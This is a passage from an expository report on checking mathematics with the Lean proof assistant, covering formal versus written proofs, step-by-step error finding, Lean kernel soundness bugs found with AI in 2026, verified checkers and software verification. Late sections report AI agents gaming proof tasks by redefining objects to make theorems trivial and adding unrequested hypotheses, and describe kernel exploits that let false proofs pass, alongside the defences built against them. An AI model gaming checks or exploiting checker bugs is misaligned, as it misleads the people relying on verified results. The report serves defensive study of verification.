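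Few definitions have such a perfect test, but weaker tests also help. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructs eight of the infinite families and 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, and proves that each group is simple and has the right number of elements. The smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, has 7,920 elements, and a misprint in its construction would very probably change that number. These proofs concern Höhn's own constructions, so to use them as tests of Axiom's statement, someone would have to prove in Lean that each construction gives the same group as the definition in Tau Ceti. Even then, 11 sporadic groups, including the Monster, would lack a test.

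*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* keeps its tests in its repository, and Lean rechecks them at every build. Some tests prove that a statement is equivalent to Mathlib's version. Others prove that at least one object satisfies a definition, which guards against a vacuous statement. The repository also contains proofs of the faults in rejected formulations. When someone repairs one of these formulations, the proof of its fault should stop compiling, which shows that the repair worked.

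## Does a checked formal proof show that the written reasoning was right?

A proof that passes Lean's check shows that the theorem is true, provided it was stated faithfully in Lean. But most mathematicians will read the written proof, not the Lean code, and the check supports the written proof only where the formal proof takes the same steps.

### Two small examples

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen present two short examples of formal proofs that take different steps from the written proofs. For each, they gave GPT-6 Astra a theorem with a written proof and asked it to turn that argument into Lean code that compiles.

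The first theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The written proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concludes that it can't be negative because neither factor is. Both claims are wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Astra used it in its Lean proof without being asked to correct anything. A short proof of this kind looks like this:

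```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

A faithful translation would have had `(x - 1) * (x + 1) ^ 2` in the second line, and Lean would have rejected it, revealing the mistake.

The second theorem concerns a symmetric matrix A, meaning one whose entries satisfy aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ. It states that the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative. The written proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal, with its eigenvalues λᵢ on the diagonal, so the trace of A² is the sum of the λᵢ². Astra's Lean proof keeps the original matrix and uses symmetry instead:

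tr(A²) = Σ aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ² ≥ 0

For the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and both methods give 2. Both proofs are correct, but Lean never checked the change of basis in the written proof. If that step had been wrong, the same Lean proof would still have compiled.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of gap in OpenAI's proof that a fluid can develop unbounded speed in a finite time. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and its energy stays bounded. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal model found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started work, and GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying it. The written version, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is more than 160 pages long, and *Notes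 on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the Lean version at about 230,000 lines.

One lemma concerns a smooth function F on the plane that repeats in two directions and has an average of zero, and the function φ whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is F. The paper bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m using derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because its bound uses derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

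The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Each writes F as a sum of waves, one for every pair of whole numbers k, where |k| measures the frequency:

- Each bounded derivative of F makes the waves shrink by another factor of about 1 + |k| as the frequency rises.
- Each derivative of φ uses up one such factor.
- Getting φ from F means dividing by a number that can be nearly as small as 1/(1 + |k|), which uses up one more.

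The number of factors left over is therefore:

- paper: (m + 4) − m − 1 = 3
- Lean: (m + 5) − m − 1 = 4

With two-dimensional waves, the sum is finite if more than two factors remain. Three are enough, so the paper's bound follows from its estimate of the divisor. The Lean proof uses a general helper theorem that leaves four factors, so it needs one more derivative at the start. The discrepancy is not a sign of a mistake in the paper, but a reader has to work that out by hand because Lean checked a different bound.

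**The pressure bound.** The second discrepancy is in a proof that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The argument needs a limit on a certain pressure term within a region of radius R:

- paper: (C/R) · [(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)]
- Lean: C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)]

Here B measures the size of the difference between the two solutions, A measures how steeply that difference varies, and C is a constant. The last terms of the two bounds are equal once the paper's is multiplied out, but only the Lean bound involves A. The paper limits B in terms of A but does not limit A in terms of B, so one cannot eliminate A from the Lean bound to recover the paper's.

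The proofs also differ. The paper cites a known theorem about the operators that recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof uses an easier version of that theorem, plus an inequality that brings in the derivative that A measures. The formal proof may avoid the cited theorem because an agent would have to prove it in Lean if the library lacked it. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment. The paper's result holds at "almost every" moment, which allows a negligible set of exceptions.

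When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare each passage with the Lean code, it described the discrepancy in just over three minutes. The prompts named the passages and mentioned the researchers' concern, which made the task easier than finding the discrepancies unaided. The researchers describe their own manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming. Two passages are also too few to show how much of the paper the formal proof follows. Bastounis and colleagues expect similar gaps in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, but they have examined it only preliminarily.

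Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows the theorem itself to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the dispute as one over whether the formal statement matches the informal one, but both discrepancies are inside the proof. In its repository, OpenAI promises formalizations of the "results" in its papers, which could mean only the main theorems or every lemma as well.

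### How much does the formal proof support the written one?

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that in such cases a correct formal proof tells the reader nothing about whether the written proof is correct. This is too strong, because a formal proof at least rules out a false conclusion. Suppose 20 of 100 written proofs contain a serious error, and 10 of those 20 also reach a false conclusion. Lean will not accept a proof of those 10 conclusions. Of the other 90 written proofs, 10 contain a serious error, so the error rate falls from 20 to 11 percent. The reduction is smaller for theorems that experts already believed, because few errors in the written proofs of such theorems lead to false conclusions. A formal proof also supports each part of the written proof that it actually follows.

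An undetected error in the written proof can do harm even if the theorem is true. Mathematicians read proofs partly for methods they can use elsewhere, and a method that rests on a mistake may fail there. Bastounis and colleagues add that future AI models will train on the written proofs, including the wrong ones.

### Why the first accepted proof often departs from its source

These gaps follow from the way most systems produce formal proofs. Bastounis and colleagues describe the usual loop:

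1. Start with a faithful formal statement and a written proof.
2. Have the model write a formal proof, using the written one as a guide.
3. Run Lean on it.
4. If Lean rejects the proof, return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

The written proof is used only in step 2, and no later step compares the formal proof with it. If the written proof contains a false step, Lean will reject every complete translation that keeps that step. The loop can then end only if the model changes the argument, so any formal proof that Lean accepts is not a faithful translation of the written one.

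A faithful translation of a correct written proof can pass, but so can any other correct proof of the same theorem. The loop stops at the first proof Lean accepts, which is often the one that's easiest to write in Lean. In the matrix example, the written argument needs a theorem about diagonalizing matrices, while Astra's version needs only the definition of symmetry. Reinforcement learning that rewards accepted proofs would encourage the same shortcuts, since it gives a faithful proof and a replacement the same score.

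Back-translation has the same weakness for proofs as for statements, and someone would also have to compare the reasoning with the original.

### Do models follow a proof that someone has altered?

To measure how often models depart from their source, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, altered written proofs and checked whether the formal versions changed too. They used 244 problems from miniF2F and 500 from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions. They made 2,637 small edits of three kinds:

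- *Number edits.* In the argument "from 2x + 3 = 17 we get 2x = 14, so x = 7", for example, 14 becomes 16.
- *Symbol edits.* A plus sign becomes a minus sign, or ≥ becomes ≤.
- *Step deletions.* The justification for a claim disappears, but the claim stays.

A faithful formal version of the first example would contain `2 * x = 16`, even though Lean would then reject the proof. After a deletion, a faithful version would leave the claim unproved or assume it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, classified each output as following the edit, restoring the original, or unclear. The table gives the share of miniF2F outputs that followed edits to the written proof, excluding unclear ones.

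| Model | Number edits | Symbol edits | Step deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1% | 8.3% | 21.4% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3% | 8.3% | 18.5% |
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 7.3% | 3.6% | 42.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 8.3% | 7.9% | 25.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.1% | 2.6% | 37.1% |
| ProofFlow | 32.6% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| ProofBridge | 39.4% | 44.9% | 13.6% |

Of the seven systems, only ProofFlow and ProofBridge were built to translate written proofs. Across both problem sets, ProofFlow followed 26.1 percent of number and symbol edits and ProofBridge followed 41.8 percent, while the other five averaged 6.3 percent. Even ProofBridge often restored the original number or symbol. For example, one altered solution had a step rewriting 4 as 5², but ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2² in Lean.

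The smallest model's 42.6 percent on deletions is misleading because about two thirds of the outputs counted as following the edit had no proof. Without those, its rate falls to 12.9 percent. People often want a formalizer to fill small gaps, but Gui and colleagues deleted only reasoning that the original proof stated explicitly. A model that restores this reasoning without flagging it can't show the reader that a written proof is incomplete.

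The models followed edits to the theorem more often than edits to its proof. ProofBridge followed about 80 percent of number and symbol edits in miniF2F statements. Gemini followed only about 23 percent and usually restored the original theorem, perhaps because it recalled these public problems or inferred the intended statements. Failing to follow an edit to the theorem is more serious than failing to follow one to the proof, because the formal proof is then of a different theorem from the user's.

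Gui and colleagues also paraphrased the problems and their proofs without changing the mathematics. On miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover's rate of fully correct formalizations ranged from 1.2 percent on the original wording to 12.7 percent on one paraphrase. ProofBridge scored higher than Gemini on the original wording (21.3 versus 17.2 percent) but lower on all four paraphrases.

These results probably don't apply directly to the agents of late 2026. Most of the models were small, four were provers trained to find proofs rather than translate them, and each model had one attempt. The prompts also asked for Lean code that compiles, which conflicts with preserving a false step. Gui and colleagues suggest that asking models to keep errors and gaps might help. But a much stronger model can behave the same way when the prompt asks for working code, as Astra did when it corrected the wrong factorization.

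### Checking one step at a time

A formal proof of the whole theorem can go around a mistake, so some systems formalize the written steps one by one. Gui and colleagues mention two from 2025: StepProof, which works in Isabelle, and Safe, which applies formal verification to the steps of a language model's mathematical reasoning. A newer system from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, tries to find the first wrong step in a written proof:

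1. *Split.* A language model divides the written steps into smaller moves. It records what each move may assume and what remains to be proved afterwards. Olympiad proofs had about 16 moves on average.
2. *Select.* The model rates how suspicious each move looks. FaithSieve selects the earliest suspicious one and some of the moves before it, in all 1,720 of the 5,458 moves in the olympiad proofs.
3. *State the claim.* The model turns each selected move into an explicit claim, for example that a new fact follows from earlier ones or that a list of cases covers every possibility.
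4. *Translate.* SymPy settles plain arithmetic. For other claims, the model writes a Lean statement, and a language-model judge scores how faithful it is. The model revises statements with low scores.
5. *Prove or refute.* An agent tries to prove claims that look right and to refute claims that look wrong, with a limit of ten minutes.
6. *Decide.* FaithSieve reports the first step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, the language model weighs everything and gives its own verdict.

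The written proof must be split into steps because a good prover can reach the conclusion without using a faulty step. Suppose a written proof derives b from a, and then c from b. If a prover derives c directly from a, it hasn't tested either step.

The faithfulness score combines three scores between 0 and 1, for the premises, the conclusion and the statement as a whole:

score = √(premises × conclusion) × whole

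A Lean statement with a perfect conclusion, half of its premises and an overall score of 0.9 would get a total of √(0.5 × 1) × 0.9 ≈ 0.64. A statement that reverses an implication fails regardless of its total.

In one example, a written proof arrives at the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concludes that a = 4/3. Lean proved that a cannot be 4/3, so FaithSieve had caught a real error. But Wang and colleagues make an arithmetic mistake in their written explanation of the error. They say that adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 24, so a = 4/5, when it actually gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. The formal proof is still correct, because Lean checked only that a is not 4/3.

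### What the step checks found

Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 proofs of olympiad problems and 200 proofs from university mathematics, all written by GPT-4o. Doctoral students in mathematics had marked the first error in each wrong proof. The researchers compared FaithSieve, which used GPT-5.4, with the same model reading the whole proof and giving a verdict at once.

| | Olympiad, GPT-5.4 alone | Olympiad, FaithSieve | University, GPT-5.4 alone | University, FaithSieve |
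|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict and right step | 72.3% | 81.4% | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| Correct proofs flagged as wrong | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 | 22 of 130 | 9 of 130 |
| Wrong proofs accepted | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 | 4 of 70 | 6 of 70 |

On these two sets, FaithSieve raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-5.4 alone and was better at locating errors, but it accepted at least as many wrong proofs. It would have saved a good deal of time for a user who has to look into every alarm, but it would not have helped a user whose main concern is to keep wrong proofs out.

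The researchers then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed to the olympiad result:

| Version | Right verdict and right step |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4% |
| Small moves, but no Lean or arithmetic checks | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 72.3% |
| Lean checks, with the faithfulness filter loosened or off | 70.9% |
| Lean checks on whole written steps, without splitting | 60.9% |

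Using small moves with formal checks scored eight points higher than using small moves alone. But formal evidence about the wrong claim can be worse than none. Without splitting the reasoning into small moves, the system did much worse than GPT-5.4 alone, and without the usual faithfulness filter it did slightly worse.

The filter is also unreliable. Two experts examined 135 of the Lean statements and considered 20 unfaithful. The filter had accepted 13 of these 20, including 6 that were vacuous or trivial. Of the statements it accepted, 89 percent were faithful, but mainly because the model had translated most claims correctly. The splitting can go wrong too. In a separate check of 50 proofs, it preserved the location of the first error in only 43.

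### What the checks cost

FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem with GPT-5.4, roughly 137 times as many as a direct verdict, which took about 900. To test whether using as many tokens would help without Lean, Wang and colleagues ran a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 200 reasoning problems involving arithmetic, shuffled objects and matching brackets. FaithSieve gave the right verdict and step for 61.0 percent of the problems. A majority vote among 241 direct verdicts, which used about as many tokens, was right on 51.0 percent. The best alternative without Lean, an agent that split the proof and debated possible errors, reached 55.5 percent with 83 percent of the tokens.

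The vote failed because the model kept making the same mistakes. On 90 of the 200 problems, it gave the same answer all 241 times. On another 44, the right answer appeared among the votes but was not the most common.

Checking a difficult proof may still take far fewer tokens than finding it. If an olympiad proof takes about a page, the same treatment of OpenAI's 160-page paper would use around 20 million tokens. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion output tokens while solving the problem. Checking would actually take many more than 20 million, because research proofs need definitions that Mathlib lacks and their steps are harder, but even a thousand times as many would be less than a sixth of what the agents produced.

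### When Lean cannot settle a step

A step may be correct even if the attempt to prove it fails, as with equivalence proofs. The translation may even have made a true claim false by dropping an assumption. FaithSieve therefore marks a step it can't prove as inconclusive, unless Lean has proved the step's negation or a counterexample, in which case it counts the step as refuted.

How much an unproved step should worry the reader depends on the prover. Suppose that 5 of 100 steps are wrong and that every translation is faithful:

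| | Prover settles 80% of correct steps | Prover settles 98% of correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps left unproved | 19 | about 2 |
| Wrong steps left unproved | 5 | 5 |
| Share of unproved steps that are wrong | 21% | about 72% |

Four out of five steps that the weaker prover fails to prove are correct, so a failure is weak evidence of an error. A failure by the stronger prover is a good reason to look closely at the step, but only if the prover can usually prove correct steps of that kind. In a field with few definitions in Mathlib, even a strong prover may leave many correct steps unproved.

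Step-by-step checking would catch the mistake in the factorization example, because setting x = 0 refutes the claimed equation. In the Navier–Stokes paper, it would require a proof of the four-derivative bound itself. But Lean checks whether a claim follows, not whether the author's reason for it is a good one. The step "7 is prime, so 8 is even" would pass, because 8 is even regardless. A proof made of such steps would contain only true claims, but a reader couldn't rely on its explanation.

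## Can the proof checker itself be wrong?

Yes. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that allows this is called a soundness bug.

One false theorem is enough to prove everything. Suppose that the kernel accepts a proof of 0 = 1. Lean can also prove that 0 is not 1, and any statement P follows from the two together:

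```lean
theorem anything (h : (0 : ℕ) = 1) (P : Prop) : P :=
  absurd h Nat.zero_ne_one
```

Someone who can exploit a soundness bug to prove 0 = 1 can prove any statement P, including the Riemann hypothesis or its negation. If 0 = 1 holds, then so does "0 = 1 or P". Since 0 = 1 is false, P must hold.

The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct proof, only wastes time. Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead a reader. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue check marks beside a tiny, nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem. The bug was in a function that extracts parts of a text, not in the kernel. The check marks in the editor are therefore not enough reason to trust a stranger's code.

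### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about repeating a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number leads to 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that an AI system had helped write. It contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of `False`, which should have no proof.

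As de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the disproof relied on two unrelated mistakes. Lean's kernel omitted a check on one part of certain complicated data types. nanoda made that check but omitted a different one. In the part that Lean's kernel left unchecked, the disproof placed an invalid expression of a kind that the old version of nanoda accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's mistake, and the current version, which no longer had it, would have rejected the disproof.

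Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, suggested that both bugs came to light at about the same time because models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available.

A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied the design of the faulty part. An additional kernel adds little protection against faults in the parts it copies from the first.

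Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report. Only a program that sends a definition straight to the kernel could trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads ordinary source code catches the invalid expression. Some people therefore proposed restricting such programs. De Moura calls this misguided because an attacker could also write compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

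The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the exploit worked even with comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a less serious bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting that bug required hostile code to run in the same process as the kernel, and it did not affect comparator's separate check.

### The bug hunt of August 2026

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel for bugs with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve fixes and precautions from these weeks, including those for Kumar's and Hulin's bugs. It describes five of the problems as definite soundness bugs. Two of those five could also be exploited against comparator unless the user ran another kernel too.

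OpenAI's internal models went on to find three more routes to a proof of `False`. De Moura published a postmortem of the hunt on August 24, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes the repairs:

- *Remembered answers.* The kernel saves time by remembering which expressions it has found equal. Its test can miss some equalities, so it may confirm that a = b and b = c but fail to confirm that a = c. The memory joined such answers together anyway, and a verdict could then depend on which questions had come earlier.
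- *A wrong "no".* If the kernel could not tell whether an expression was a proposition, it answered "no" instead of rejecting the input. It then skipped a safety check.
- *An overflowing counter.* Lean counts how many references to an object are still in use. Forcing this counter past its maximum corrupted the memory, and on a machine with at least 18 GB free, an attacker could turn that into a false proof.

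The other kernels gave mixed protection:

| Bug | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a data type (Collatz) | old version accepted the proof through a different bug | had the same bug |
| Remembered answers | rejected both exploits | not reported |
| A wrong "no" | accepted the false proof | probably not affected |
| Overflowing counter | not affected | not reported, but it runs on Lean's runtime |

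The third bug is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a second kernel, because nanoda, an independent program, accepted the same false proof. Running current versions of both extra kernels would probably have stopped all four, but an attacker who knew which kernels a user ran could look for a false proof that they would all accept.

### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, argues that Lean's design invites such bugs. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the two classic designs for a proof assistant. In the older one, which Isabelle follows, a theorem is a protected kind of value that only a small set of trusted functions can create. Tactics call these functions, and the system doesn't have to keep the proof afterwards. In Lean's design, tactics build the whole proof as an object, which the kernel then checks.

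Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, objects first that stored proofs use a lot of memory for little benefit. They are supposed to help because a second program can check them, but Paulson knew of no case where a second program had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

The other objection is to the size of the kernel. Systems that store proofs tend to build data types and recursion into it. Isabelle instead derives them from a few basic principles, outside the kernel. This is laborious, but a mistake in the derivation cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He recommends that people who care most about soundness use the related systems HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

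The claim about second checkers was soon out of date. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every additional kernel mistake that Selsam had found by then. These were deliberate tests, not errors in anyone's real proof, but they did get past the official kernel. In de Moura's view, another main advantage of stored proofs is that a kernel can check them in its own process, isolated from the untrusted program that produced them.

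The developers have moved partway towards Paulson's view on the size of the kernel. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying Lean's kernel. Breitner wrote a tool, lean-inductive-models, that can construct any of Lean's inductive data types from five basic ones, much as Isabelle does. The tool also caught both exploits of the remembered-answers bug. But Breitner thinks critics exaggerated the theoretical worry about the data types in the Collatz case, because the theory always seemed plausible and the hard part was the bookkeeping needed to implement it.

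### A checker with a proof of its own

Using more kernels makes an undetected bug less likely, but a proof about the kernel can rule out a whole class of bugs. Carneiro has been working on such a proof for lean4lean for years. In late July, while that work was still unfinished, Breitner asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use.

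Breitner's later checker, con-leche, instead comes with a general proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it doesn't have to justify every step as it runs. In the model, each type corresponds to a set and each object of that type to a member of the set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, and a proof of `False` would have to be a member of it, so con-leche can't accept one. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, credits Claude Fable and Opus with writing both the program and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

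con-leche is itself written in Lean, so a bug in Lean's compiler or in the runtime, the software that manages memory while a program runs, could still spoil its answer. The overflowing counter was a bug of this sort. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and used Aeneas, a verification tool, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. The Rust version is called con-ron. A compiler bug would have to affect both languages in the same way to mislead both checkers.

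Since October, Lean has included both, along with nanoda and lean4lean. The command `lake check` exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can do to the computer. Adding `--paranoid` runs all the kernels. The main defences cover different dangers:

| Defence | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Listing a theorem's axioms | `sorry` and added axioms | kernel bugs, and code that tampers with Lean as it runs |
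| Rebuilding and rechecking in a sandbox | code that does not compile, harmful code, tampering during the build | kernel bugs |
| Other kernels | a bug in one kernel | a bug that all of them share |
| con-leche | programming mistakes in the checker, flaws in Lean's logic | compiler, runtime and hardware faults |
| con-ron as well | a fault in only one of the two compilers or runtimes | a fault common to both |

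Some trust is unavoidable. The proof about con-leche assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a mistake through. The checkers also depend on compilers, processors, memory, and libraries for arithmetic with very large numbers. Lean now requires a 2023 or later version of one such library, GMP, because bugs in older versions could in rare cases make Lean accept false results. Running the check on different machines guards against a random hardware fault.

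### Buzzard's four questions and the Riemann hypothesis

In a post on Xena, Buzzard lists four questions to ask when someone says that Lean has checked a theorem. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them for the proof that Alpöge released on November 20, a library of 17 million lines. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also ran many of the checks with Claude Code and published the results the same day.

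1. *Does the formal statement match the informal one?* Alpöge used Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had already reviewed.

2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof. This can take serious hardware. When Buzzard tried to compile the 13-million-line Fermat proof, as Xena recounts, the computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to provide temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB.

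3. *Does the code prove the theorem as stated?* Volunteers put the statement into a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar function of con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also found the project's 8,322 Mathlib files identical, byte for byte, to the official ones, so nobody had quietly changed the definition of the zeta function.

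4. *Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?* Other kernels are the main test here. By the evening of November 20, Sutherland had these results:

| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, file by file | accepted all 175,187 files | not given |
| Lean's kernel, on the exported proof | still running | – |
| nanoda | accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | accepted all files, 5 of them after a rerun with a higher step limit | not given |
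| con-leche, newest version | accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36 | no verdict | – |

The shipped versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped because they didn't support one of the data types in the proof, not because they found a mistake. The community's statement the next day lists con-ron and Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. All these checkers read a plain data file, so no malicious code in the Lean source could have interfered with them.

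The extra kernels mattered because Alpöge's library used Lean 4.33.1, and the fixes for the three August bugs came in version 4.34.0, so the kernel that first compiled the proof may still have had them. The newer checkers make it extremely unlikely that the proof exploits one of these bugs. The community declared full confidence in the proof one day after its release.

The exported proof takes up 62 GB when unpacked, and rechecking it with comparator needs about 100 GB of memory. Paulson's complaint about the resources that stored proofs require is therefore still partly valid. De Moura accepts that the present method will not scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines. He says the developers are working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

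### Do AI agents exploit kernel bugs on their own?

An agent told to prove a difficult theorem might look for a kernel bug instead of a proof. Breitner wrote on December 3 that nobody had seen an agent try this without being explicitly asked, apart from publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. OpenAI's agent produced two of the known exploits during a search for bugs, which fits this account. The Collatz case is less clear because de Moura does not say what Kumar asked the model to do.

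The evidence that agents cheat in other ways is stronger. Arnal and colleagues found that many models redefined a mathematical object to make a theorem trivial, and the agent in the double-rounding project added unrequested hypotheses. Both tricks are much easier than finding a kernel bug, which may be why agents have not needed one. Frozen statements and comparator now block these tricks. An agent trying to cheat would then have more reason to look for a kernel bug, and OpenAI's models have found such bugs. Running several kernels on AI-written proofs is therefore sensible, even though nobody has yet documented an unprompted attack on a kernel.

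### Is a kernel bug more likely than a wrong statement?

For work done in good faith, a mistranslated statement is far more likely than an error in the proof checker. The kernel bugs of 2026 that could produce a false theorem needed specially constructed input, which an honest author is very unlikely to write by accident. Mistranslations occur in ordinary use, and AI auditors found them in 11 of the 50 carefully reviewed *Annals* statements.

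A small example shows both risks. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind a website written by instances of a language model. All six kernel checks accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the website went beyond what the files proved, and the review left twenty further discrepancies for later. Two files also no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean.

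A theorem's axiom list can change when Lean is updated, even if nobody edits the theorem. After one update, eight theorems depended on an axiom that their pages said they did not use. The new version of Lean contained a different proof of a basic fact, and that proof used one of the three standard axioms. The theorems were still true, but anyone comparing axiom lists needs to know which version of Lean produced them. The list that `lake check` prints does not show which axioms a particular theorem uses, because it covers everything in the export, including Lean's own basic library. It included all three standard axioms even for a project whose only theorem used none.

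The risk of a kernel bug is also easier to remove than the risk of a mistranslated theorem. Once the developers have repaired a kernel, anyone can recheck old proofs without understanding them, and con-leche took only a few minutes to check even 17 million lines. Rechecking with a repaired kernel won't catch a mistranslation, so someone has to compare the theorem with its source.

For a famous theorem with a short statement, testing the checker can be more important than checking the formal statement. This was true of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already reviewed its one-line statement, so a mistake there was unlikely. The proof was too long for anyone to read, and a false one would have attracted worldwide attention.

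## Does the method work outside mathematics?

Outside mathematics, autoformalization works best for software, because machine code is already precise enough to reason about formally and a proof can cover millions of inputs that nobody could test one by one. Company rules can also be translated into logic, though people may disagree about what the rules mean. In engineering, medicine and everyday life, a prover can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but most of the premises rest on measurements and estimates.

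| Field | Formal statement | Who can say that it is right | What no prover can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | a theorem | its author or other experts | what the author meant |
| Software | what a program should do | its developers and users | whether real computers behave like the model |
| Company policy | who may do what | the company | the facts of a particular case |
| Engineering and medicine | what to do in one case | specialists, in part | measurements, forecasts and vague terms |

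### Proving that a program never crashes

Proving that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what it is supposed to do, used to take too much work for most projects. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a joint project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Nobody had to write specifications for these libraries, because the project reused their fuzz tests. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and waits for it to crash. A library can't run by itself, so its developers write a harness, a small program that passes the random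 data to the library's functions. Lim and colleagues describe how the system, OSS-Verify, turns such a test into a theorem:

1. *Compile.* The library and its harness become a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. Built-in checks make the program crash if it misuses memory.
2. *State the theorem.* Software combines the machine code with formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux, and generates the claim that the fuzz test always passes.
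3. *Prove it.* Claude writes a proof, which the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checks.
4. *Repair.* If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the system generates a new theorem about the patched program.

For the theorem to hold, the program must finish normally on every input under 64 MB, without a memory error or a failed internal check. Some harnesses test more, such as whether compressing and then decompressing a file restores the original.

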